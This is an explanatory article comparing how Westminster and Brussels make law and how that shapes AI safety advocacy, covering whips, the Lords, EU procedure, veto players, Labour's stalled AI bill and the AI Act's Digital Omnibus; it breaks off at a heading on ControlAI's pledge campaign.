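# How Westminster and Brussels Institutions Shape AI Safety Advocacy

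## How laws are made in London and in Brussels

AI safety advocacy is an organised effort to win rules that reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. In Europe, much of that effort focuses on London and Brussels, where the processes for making law are very different. The two processes can be compared using a single proposal, which would legally require developers to safety-test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time) before releasing it.

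In London, ministers would have to agree to a testing duty first, and since July 2026 it has been harder to say which ministers. That month Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolished the science and technology department. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that the business department took over frontier technologies, while a new unit under the prime minister took over the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. Kanishka Narayan, formerly the junior minister for AI, now attends Cabinet without full cabinet rank, and it is unclear how much of this work he runs from day to day. A testing duty would probably need support from the business secretary, the prime minister's unit and, finally, the prime minister. It would then need a majority in the House of Commons, the elected chamber, and either the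 agreement of the unelected House of Lords or enough time to override it.

In Brussels, the European Commission, the EU's executive, would have to propose the duty. The European Parliament and the Council would then have to approve the same text, the Parliament by a majority and the Council by a weighted majority of national governments. Voters in the 27 member states elect the Parliament's 720 members (MEPs). The EU's AI Act of 2024 already imposes part of the duty. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate them, but providers don't need approval to release them. Requiring a model to pass an evaluation before release would need new legislation.

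The organisations that press for such rules want different things. In London, ControlAI lobbies MPs and peers for binding rules and a ban on superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in most domains). PauseAI UK wants a halt to training more powerful systems, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, advises government on preparing for extreme risks. In Brussels, the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and Pour Demain work mostly on the duties of model providers and how the Commission enforces them. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, lobbies on the same laws but is concerned mainly with surveillance and fundamental rights.

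### Why a British government usually wins

The monarch appoints as prime minister the person best able to command the confidence of the House of Commons, and appoints other ministers on the prime minister's advice. All of them should sit in the Commons or the Lords, according to official notes on a bill published by UK Parliament. So the British executive sits inside the legislature and depends on its majority there. If the Commons formally withdraws its confidence, the government has to resign or face an election. The governing party's MPs would have to defend their own seats in that election, so they seldom let a policy dispute get that far.

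On 24 August 2026 Labour had 403 voting MPs against 236 for everyone else, a working majority of 167, by the count in the Institute for Government's *How big is the Labour government's majority?* For ministers to lose a vote, 84 Labour MPs would have to cross over and join every opposition and independent member. (The explainer gives the number as 83, but on its own figures 83 rebels would leave ministers ahead by one.)

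Many of the 403 Labour MPs are ministers or ministers' unpaid aides, who are expected to vote with the government or give up the post. The Institute for Government counted 156 of them in the Commons in July 2026, including a record 61 aides. That leaves roughly 247 Labour backbenchers, and about a third of them would have to side with the Conservatives in the same vote to defeat the government.

Whips, the MPs who enforce a party's voting instructions, try to prevent that. They influence frontbench appointments and use that influence to secure loyalty. Hilary Armstrong, a former Labour chief whip, told the Institute for Government that the job included reporting, at reshuffles, on how MPs had performed in the chamber and in committees. The voting instruction is also called a whip, and parties underline the important ones three times. An MP who defies a three-line whip may lose the whip, which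 UK Parliament explains amounts to expulsion from the party. The MP keeps the seat but sits as an independent until the party restores the whip. Starmer's whips withdrew it from seven Labour MPs in July 2024, within weeks of a landslide election win. Six eventually returned, two of them only after fourteen months.

UK Parliament's *Arrangement of public business* (2022) reproduces the standing order that gives government business "precedence at every sitting", with a short list of exceptions. In each session, which usually lasts about a year, the opposition gets 20 days, backbenchers get 35, and bills from MPs who are not ministers get 13 Fridays. The opposition and backbench days go mostly to debates and motions. A backbencher's AI testing bill can therefore fail for lack of time on the 13 Fridays, even if it is well drafted and the House is sympathetic.

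*Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, by Russell, Gover and colleagues, traced 4,361 proposed amendments to 12 government bills between 2005 and 2012. Ministers proposed 886, and Parliament agreed to 839 of them. Parliament also agreed to 125 of the 3,475 proposed by everyone else but later overturned 99 of those, leaving 26, or under 1%.

Those numbers alone make the government look more in control than it is. The researchers found that 60% of the government amendments with real policy content followed pressure from parliamentarians outside the government. Typically, an MP or peer withdraws an amendment because a minister has promised to consider it, and the minister later proposes a version drafted by government lawyers. Some of the failed amendments were never meant to change the law. Opposition members propose "probing" amendments to make a minister explain a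 clause, and some told the researchers that theirs would have made the bill nonsensical if passed.

*Legislation at Westminster* (Russell and Gover, 2017) also reports that ministers reshape bills before publishing them because they expect trouble from their own side. Counting amendments cannot capture these changes. All 12 bills date from years when governments had smaller majorities than Burnham's, so concessions may be harder to win now. But in each of these routes, the change becomes law because a minister decides to make it.

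### The stages of a bill, and what the Lords can do

A bill can start in either House and goes through the same stages in both, as UK Parliament's *Bill stages* sets out. First reading is a formal presentation without debate. At second reading, members debate the bill's general principles. At committee stage, members examine the bill in detail and can amend it, and the whole House can make further amendments at report stage. The House makes its final decision at third reading. A testing duty could be proposed in its own bill or as an amendment to a government bill on a related subject, such as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

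Once the second House has finished with a bill, it sends any changes back to the first, which can accept them, reject them or propose new ones. This exchange, known as ping-pong, continues until both Houses agree, according to the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament*. If they deadlock, the bill falls. If they agree, royal assent, now a formality, turns the bill into law.

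On paper, the Lords looks like an equal partner to the Commons, and ministers do not control it. In mid-2026 Labour held 215 of its roughly 767 seats and the Conservatives 242, according to UK Parliament's *Lords membership*. Another 154 belonged to Crossbenchers, who have no party and often decide close votes. Labour and Conservative governments both regularly lose votes there.

Governments rarely lose a bill to the Lords. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, a bill that the Commons passes in two successive sessions can go for royal assent even if the Lords rejects it both times. A year must separate the Commons' second reading in the first session from its third reading in the second, and the Lords must receive the bill at least a month before each session ends. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* puts the practical minimum delay at 13 months. For bills that deal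 only with tax and spending, it is one month. Governments have used the main procedure for just seven bills, most recently the Hunting Act 2004, largely because peers see little point in defeating a bill that can return and pass without their consent. The Acts do not cover bills that start in the Lords, which matters to anyone planning a campaign.

The Lords' power to delay bills can still win concessions from ministers. In September 2024, Starmer's government introduced a bill to remove the last hereditary peers, a manifesto promise. Peers defeated ministers on it by 284 votes to 239 in July 2025, according to the voting record for UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2025). It became law only in March 2026, after ministers had agreed to give extra life peerages to the opposition and the Crossbenchers. The House of Lords Library counted 26 former hereditary members on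 the list that followed in May. The law still ended the hereditary right to a seat. Peers were also fighting over their own membership, and they would probably be less persistent over model evaluations.

Russell and Gover conclude that the Lords alone cannot force the government to change policy. But ministers often back down when their own backbenchers in the Commons share the peers' concern, as happened over Tony Blair's identity cards. When the Lords defeat the government, the question goes back to the Commons, where those backbenchers must take a position in public.

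### The EU's ordinary legislative procedure

Most EU laws, including the AI Act, go through the procedure in Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Only the Commission can start this procedure, apart from a few exceptions elsewhere in the treaties. This power is called the right of initiative. MEPs and governments can usually only ask the Commission for a bill, and it can decline if it gives reasons. The Commission can also alter its proposal until the Council has acted, and for most of the procedure governments need unanimity to amend the proposal against the Commission's wishes.

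Parliament takes its position first, by a majority of the votes cast. A committee prepares the text, and one of its members, the rapporteur, writes the draft and negotiates for Parliament. The Council, where each government sends a minister, then either accepts Parliament's text, which makes it law, or adopts its own position. Parliament has three months, or four with an extension, to respond to that position. To reject or amend it, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, so absent MEPs count in the Council's favour. If the Council cannot accept the amendments, a conciliation committee drawn equally from both sides has six weeks, or eight with an extension, to find a joint text. Both institutions must then approve that text, or the proposal fails.

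Parliament and the Council seldom reach the last stages of the procedure in Article 294. Instead, each settles a negotiating position and sends a small team to a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which the Commission also takes part. Trilogues are not in Article 294; the institutions developed them as a shortcut. When the teams have a deal, MEPs vote on it in plenary and ministers adopt it in the Council. Either institution could still refuse, but reopening one clause at that point could undo the rest of the deal. The AI Act was negotiated this way and took about three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the Council's final vote in May 2024.

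The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Any 13 governments can therefore block a law, as can any four or more that represent over 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have close to half of the EU's people, but they need a fourth government, of any size, to block a law.

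No one in Brussels has as much control over a majority as the British whips do. MEPs can dismiss the Commission, but only as a whole and with two-thirds of the votes cast, and no one loses office when a bill is defeated. Parliament's political groups tell their members how to vote, and members mostly comply. But no group has close to a majority on its own, and group leaders have no ministerial posts to offer. Supporters of a law have to build a majority for it, and the next law may need a different one.

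### Delegated and implementing acts

The Commission adds much of a law's detail after the final vote. Under Article 290, it can adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend non-essential parts of the law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power. Parliament, by a majority of all its members, or the Council, by qualified majority, can veto a delegated act within a set period, but neither can rewrite it. The Commission can, for example, use a delegated act to change the amount of training computation above which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

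An implementing act, under Article 291, governs how a law is carried out where the same conditions need to apply across the EU, but it cannot amend the law. A committee of officials from the member states usually oversees it. Under the stricter procedure, the Commission cannot adopt the act if a qualified majority of the committee votes against it, unless the Commission wins on appeal. Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers but has no veto. The Commission can use an implementing act to approve a code of practice under the AI Act, which model providers voluntarily follow to show compliance, and give the code general validity throughout the EU.

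The difference between delegated and implementing acts determines whom to lobby about a testing requirement. The duty to test would have to be in the law itself. A later change to the list of models it covers might come as a delegated act, which a majority of MEPs can block. If the procedure for submitting test results came as an implementing act, an official from a national ministry would have more say over it than any MEP.

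### Veto players

Political scientists use the term veto player for an actor whose consent is needed to change the status quo. George Tsebelis, who developed the theory in the 1990s and set it out at length in *Veto Players* (2002), argues that a law can change only if there is an alternative that every veto player prefers to it. Adding a veto player can shrink the set of such alternatives but never enlarge it. Whoever writes the proposal chooses from this set, which gives them a lot of influence when the set is large and little when it is small.

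An extra veto player makes no difference if that player would accept whatever the others accept. Tsebelis calls this absorption, and it describes Westminster well. The Commons majority can formally veto anything ministers propose, but it usually agrees with them because they lead the same party. The Lords can block a bill only for a limited time. The government is therefore usually the only veto player that matters, and it also writes the proposal. In the EU, the Commission, Parliament and the Council answer to different people and often have different aims. The Council is also made up of national governments, several of which may have to be persuaded separately.

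The hypothesis is that the government decides what becomes law in London, while several institutions share that power in Brussels. If so, a petition, debate or Lords amendment on AI testing should not change British law unless it gets ministers to act, even if many parliamentarians support it, while a convinced prime minister could deliver nearly everything advocates ask for. In Brussels, advocates should be able to get a clause into the text through one institution, but then see the others bargain part of it away. They should rarely get everything they want there, and blocking a rule should be easier than passing one.

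The contrast may not be so clean. Burnham's reorganisation has spread AI policy across more departments, and Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that people in the field would now have to speak with "three times as many people". If each of those departments can stall a testing duty, London also has several veto players, though they argue in private. Brussels has only one at the start of the process, because MEPs and governments cannot vote on a testing duty until the Commission proposes it.

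## Getting a law proposed: ministers in London, the Commission in Brussels

A British government bill can start as a line in an election manifesto, a plan that officials have wanted for years, or a reaction to a scandal. A department then has to win a place for it in the legislative programme. Departments bid well before a parliamentary session begins, and there are usually more bids than places, so a Cabinet committee chooses among the bids. The King announces the programme when he opens the session, in a speech that ministers write.

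The department also needs the rest of the government to agree. In what civil servants call a write-round, its minister sends the other ministers concerned a description of the policy and asks them to approve it. If the policy were a duty to safety-test frontier models, the Treasury might object to the cost of a regulator, and the Foreign Office might object that it would cause a dispute with Washington. If ministers cannot settle an objection among themselves, the prime minister may have to. The department's lawyers send instructions to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, whose specialists draft government bills.

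Outsiders have no right to take part in most of this. They can try to get a promise into a manifesto, which helps later because the Lords, by convention, does not vote down a manifesto bill at second reading. They can also respond to a consultation if ministers hold one. But the write-round is confidential, so advocates may never learn which department objected to their idea, or why.

### Labour's promise of binding rules

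In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and it listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would come the following year and would make binding the voluntary agreements under which companies let the AI Security Institute test their models.

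No bill came in 2025. Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces a Lords debate of 8 January 2026 in which one speaker complained that ministers had "stalled". The speaker argued that companies had to prepare for rules that might be heavy-handed without knowing what they would be. A new session and a new prime minister followed later in 2026, but there was still no bill by early December.

Burnham's abolition of the technology department probably made a write-round harder to start, since a department has to start it. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned. Later that month Narayan (2026), the AI minister, replied to a letter from Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee. Narayan confirmed that he had not written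 to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, though he had published an article on it in the *Times*. A letter to colleagues could have started a write-round. He added only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

He was blunter at Labour's autumn conference, where he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain had already, in effect, banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country.

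The copyright half of this argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers can train on material they own or license. Those who copy without permission risk a lawsuit from the owners, but probably not criminal prosecution. Another lawyer, Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, pointed to the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. This is a bigger problem for Narayan's argument, because most frontier training happens in other countries. Labour's promise was about the companies developing the most powerful models, and a testing duty could apply to any model they sell in Britain, wherever they trained it.

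Narayan (2026) sounded more open to a bill in his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He said the government would legislate "wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone", and that no country could deal with these risks by itself. He compared the AI Security Institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Britain set up because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for expert institutions but an odd one for doing without a statute, since Parliament created the factory inspectors by an Act and gave them a law to enforce, while the AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation.

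### Would a law cost Britain access to new models?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a different reason on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, which advocates have been pressing for. He said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

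Reynolds was claiming that a British law would do little good, because the main developers are American and Chinese, and that it would do harm, because those developers might keep their models out of Britain. Byrne's answer to the first claim, which Constantin also reports, is that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, had taken the second claim seriously. It said some companies might leave the British market if Britain imposed requirements they did not already meet. The EU is a bigger market, so companies are more likely to change their products for the EU than for Britain. The paper still recommended regulating frontier AI, in line with the EU's rules and companies' existing commitments. On this reasoning, the risk of companies leaving depends on how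 far a British law goes beyond what they already do. A duty to evaluate the most capable models would add little, since the AI Act already contains one, but a duty to pass a test before release would add a lot more.

GovAI has also collected the best data on the question. For *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, its researchers examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The researchers found 68 such cases and tentatively put 56 of them down mainly to regulation. (Seven and eleven per cent of 375 come to about 26 and 41, so the 68 seem to count the two markets separately.)

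Companies sometimes hold models back because of the law, so Reynolds is right to think about it. But the delays were mostly due to data protection law, especially its rules on training on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays, which the researchers attribute to tougher enforcement and slower guidance from its regulators. That suggests a clear rule with a predictable regulator would reduce access less than the same rule under a regulator that gives vague guidance.

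The delays also mattered less than the percentages suggest. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a leading index of capabilities. The EU did once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could use the model through its programming interface from the first day. Meta had the highest rates of the four companies, about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU. The researchers found no publicly released model that a company had delayed in or withheld from either market in the first five months of 2026.

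None of this refutes Reynolds, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. Nobody has yet observed how companies respond when a government enforces a safety rule on frontier models, let alone when a country of Britain's size does so by itself. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should treat delays as one factor in designing AI rules, which seems about right.

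Others have relied too heavily on the 7% figure. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites it as evidence against the clause on AI developers that ministers added to their own cyber security bill in October 2026, but the figure mostly measures the effect of a different kind of law. The clause itself weakens Reynolds's argument, because ministers would be unlikely to have asked for powers over foreign developers if they thought any such power would drive those developers away.

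Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing a law. In 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to pull Fable, its widely available model, and the version of Mythos it offered to selected users. The GovAI researchers think American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

Officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites. This narrower worry is harder to dismiss, because companies show the institute unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if its findings could lead to a fine. A law could compel access to models on sale in Britain, but it would be much harder to compel an American company to hand over a model it has not released anywhere.

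### Whom ministers meet

Companies have many chances to make the access argument to ministers in person. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, lgonza and a co-author counted meetings in the government's transparency records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department, which then led on AI, held 314 of the meetings, none of them with ControlAI. They put the ratio of industry to other voices at that department at 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry voices together.

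The post declares a conflict of interest. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was founded with help from some ControlAI staff. ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft, and the post ends by recommending that people fund ControlAI. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. If the department held 314 meetings with industry and 28 with everyone else, the ratio would be about eleven to one, so the post must use different definitions for different rows.

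Still, anyone can check the underlying records. The log from DSIT (2025), the former technology department, shows that Kyle met Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft on 6 January 2025 about the government's plan to expand the use of AI. The log from DSIT (2026) shows that his successor, Liz Kendall, met Universal Music Group about copyright and the computing company CoreWeave about infrastructure. Each entry gives the meeting's purpose in a line or less. Going by these examples, many of the 530 meetings probably had little to do with safety rules for frontier models, though they still gave companies a working relationship with the people who would decide on such rules.

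The comparison with ControlAI is also lopsided, as the paper acknowledges. ControlAI spent its time briefing backbench MPs and peers, with about three staff on that work, though it also briefed the prime minister's office. The records do not show whether it asked for more meetings with ministers and failed to get them. They also omit companies' contacts with special advisers and informal conversations, so the true imbalance could be larger.

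ControlAI has mostly lobbied backbenchers, in the hope that enough of them can get ministers to act. If ministers decide what becomes law, these are the wrong people to lobby, and companies have been able to talk to ministers directly. The campaign's supporters in Parliament have since turned to a superintelligence bill and a letter from MPs.

### Select committees

Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs, peers or both that investigate issues and publish recommendations. They offer outsiders the most open way into Westminster before a bill exists. Anyone can usually send written evidence, and committees invite some of those who do to speak. Outsiders can also influence which subjects a committee investigates. When the Commons business committee was planning its 2026 inquiries, the trade association techUK sent it a written submission and attended a meeting (*Priorities for growth*,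 2026). The committee chose seven subjects, including AI and the workforce.

Two committees called for AI legislation in the autumn of 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. Its inquiry lasted more than a year and drew on ten evidence sessions and over 70 written submissions. The committee's 20 recommendations include a duty of due diligence on developers and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026).

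The Joint Committee on Human Rights' report focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and redress rather than extinction or loss of control, but the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, is a Labour MP whom lgonza describes as a ControlAI supporter. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Sobel called for a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". Safety advocates could gain from a wide-ranging AI bill even if ministers wrote it with facial recognition and hiring software in mind, because they could seek amendments to it.

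*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, comes closer to the advocates' demands than any other report. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, including Byrne. The report concludes that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. It argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that a company will act when the institute judges a model less safe than the company does.

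The committee lists ten gaps in the British framework:

- The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- It has no statutory power to get access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
- Controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models are too weak.
- Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
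- They do not have to report incidents.
- The government has no power to restrict or halt deployment.
- Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
- People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

A duty to test models before release would do much to fill the second, third and fifth gaps. The committee also wants a broader statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower laws on known risks, digital rights, new criminal offences and an international convention. The committee, which has a Labour majority, has therefore concluded that the voluntary system Reynolds wants to protect is the problem.

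Twelve days later, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, in which the chairs of select committees question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He set out four principles: humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should be a force for good.

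Byrne told Burnham that these echoed the committee's report. They do, but Burnham said that his intervention had come from the AI Security Institute, talks with other leaders and conversations with the labs, including Anthropic. Some people in the industry had told him that governments needed to step in. This fits the meeting records rather well. The prime minister was hearing about the danger from his own officials and from the companies creating it.

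Burnham promised no AI bill. His commitments, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), were mostly diplomatic. Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027, and the institute would publish proposed international standards. Burnham would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the government would pass its cyber security bill. The next day, Khan (2026) pointed out in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Labour was still not committing to new laws. Within a week, Reynolds had ruled out a legal duty of independent testing, the obvious way to give the third principle some force.

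The new Cabinet committee could matter more than the principles. If several departments can stall a testing duty, a committee chaired by the prime minister is the place to overrule them, though it could also let them all object at once.

Governments have promised to reply to select committee reports within two months. They must address the recommendations but can reject them, or accept them in terms too vague to commit anyone to anything. The reply to the human rights committee was due by mid-November, and the reply to the business committee is due by 18 January 2027.

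*Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton's study of seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010, found that governments accepted about 40% of committee recommendations, at least in part, and went on to implement a similar share. Recommendations for small changes did better, but about a third of those calling for a significant change in policy also succeeded, a far higher rate than for non-government amendments to bills.

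The chance of an AI bill is probably lower than this one-in-three average, because the business secretary has just rejected the recommendation on television. Ministers may also accept recommendations because they already planned to act on them, and committees know this when they write them. Russell and Benton also thought that much of committees' influence could not be measured by counting recommendations. For example, committees can force officials to prepare a defence of their policy, or help one side of a dispute inside government. *Guardrails for growth* could well help a minister who wants a bill, if there is one.

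### How the Commission sets its agenda

The Commission works from political guidelines that its president sets out at the start of a five-year term, and from a work programme it adopts each year. The work programme lists the proposals the Commission plans to make and those it plans to withdraw. For each new law, one of its departments usually publishes a call for evidence, a short document describing the problem and the options. Anyone can comment on it for four weeks. Important proposals also get a longer public consultation.

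Officials then write an impact assessment, which compares the options, including doing nothing. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the assessment and can send it back if the evidence is poor. Finally, the Commission's other departments comment on the draft proposal, much as in a write-round, and the 27 commissioners adopt it together.

Advocates in Brussels therefore get a published text to respond to well before any vote, and usually an official whose job is to read the responses. They can also try to persuade Parliament to request a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires a majority of all MEPs. The Commission can decline, but when Ursula von der Leyen sought its presidency in 2019, she promised to answer such requests with legislation, within the limits of the treaties. A citizens' initiative with a million signatures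 also obliges the Commission to reply, but not to propose a law.

### From an expert group to the AI Act

Work on the AI Act began about three years before the Commission proposed it. In June 2018 the Commission appointed a group of 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society. The group included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In April 2019 it published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as human oversight, technical robustness and transparency.

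Membership gave people some influence, but companies had more of the seats. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote afterwards that he had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and that industry representatives had got the phrase removed. He called the outcome "ethics washing".

Von der Leyen had promised AI legislation within her first hundred days. In February 2020 she instead produced a white paper setting out options for consultation. It drew 1,215 responses, including 352 from businesses and their associations and 160 from civil society. In October 2020 Parliament used Article 225 to request laws on AI ethics and on civil liability. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first version of the impact assessment that December. It approved a revised one in March 2021, and the Commission proposed the AI Act a month later.

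The Commission kept much of the experts' work, turning several of their requirements into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. It also proposed banning a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities, which brought back a version of the red lines. European Digital Rights and dozens of other organisations had campaigned for bans in the months before, though the Commission had several other reasons to include some.

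People worried about frontier AI got much less from this stage. The Commission's proposal sorted systems by their use and set no separate duties for general-purpose models, which have no single use. MEPs and national governments added those duties later. The Commission's monopoly on proposals therefore gave it less control over the final law than one might expect, at least when the technology changed during the negotiation.

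### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission took longer to act on the request for a liability law, proposing the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. The directive would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI systems. Courts could have ordered the provider of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. In some cases they could also have presumed that a provider's fault had caused the system's harmful output, a link that victims would otherwise struggle to prove.

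Parliament and the Council were slow to take up the directive while they finished the AI Act. In its work programme of February 2025, the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal, saying it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the German conservative handling the bill for Parliament, objected strongly, but the Commission withdrew it later that year.

The Commission withdrew the directive as it was turning towards competitiveness and cutting regulation. The work programme appeared on the same day that the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European tech rules at a summit in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason. Many governments and companies had disliked the directive from the start, so the official explanation is at least plausible, but MEPs never got to test it with a vote.

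The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the Commission can withdraw a proposal before the Council has acted, if it gives reasons and does not use withdrawal as a veto. In practice, these conditions leave the Commission wide discretion. Advocates who had persuaded Parliament to ask for a law and the Commission to propose one got neither the law nor a vote on it. A separate directive from 2024 does make producers liable for defective software, and national governments have until 9 December 2026 to apply it.

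### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission can also propose changes to a law after it has passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause or grace period, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The AI part would delay the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission argued that companies could not comply in time because the European standards bodies were late in producing the technical standards. This was true, which made the delay hard to oppose. The Commission had held a call for evidence for about a month but did not carry out a full impact assessment, saying the changes were technical and urgent.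 It therefore proposed to loosen the AI Act largely without the safeguards that had delayed the original Act by several months.

More than a hundred civil society organisations campaigned against the package. But MEPs and governments were negotiating against a deadline, since the old dates would apply unless they changed the law by August. They settled their positions in March 2026 and reached a deal in May, whereas the AI Act itself had taken three years. The amendment came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline.

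Advocates did not stop the delay, but they did better on the details. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months later than before, and AI in products such as machinery and toys has until 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that the providers judge not to be high-risk. Civil society groups warned that this would hide the judgement from everyone else, and Parliament and the Council kept the requirement. They also replaced the Commission's flexible timetable, which depended on when the standards were ready, with fixed dates.

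MEPs and governments added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It has applied since 2 December 2026. Campaigners had long wanted such a ban, but the scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, probably did more to get it through. In January 2026, while they were working on their amendments, Grok was producing sexualised images of women and children at users' request.

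The duties on general-purpose models stayed almost the same. They had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, as scheduled. The companies that wrote in July 2025 had asked for a pause in these duties too.

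## Pledges, debates and backbench bills in Westminster

British MPs don't need a minister's permission to sign a statement, ask a question, apply for a debate or introduce a bill. Advocates who have failed to persuade ministers to introduce an AI bill have therefore gone to peers and to backbenchers, the MPs who are neither ministers nor opposition spokespeople.

An MP's signature on a pledge has no procedural effect. Ministers can learn from it which MPs might cause them trouble, but how much they learn depends on what each MP has promised to do. Ministers must reply to parliamentary questions, though the reply can be empty. In January 2026 an MP asked what progress the government had made on an AI bill. A week later Narayan answered that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*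 (2026).

Peers sometimes get a little more from ministers. In February, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence might arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, which would significantly affect the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Campaigners argue from the same premise, but the government went no further towards their conclusion than promising to legislate "where necessary" (Westminster Brief, 2026).

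In October, Lord Nagaraju asked whether the Lords might try out a regular slot for questions on AI, and was told that the responsible committee had no such plans. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this is because peers can already use topical questions, written questions and urgent questions to ministers.

Debates and bills take up the House's time as well as a minister's, so they are harder to get. ControlAI has spent two years recruiting parliamentarians who might ask for them.

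### ControlAI's pledge campaign

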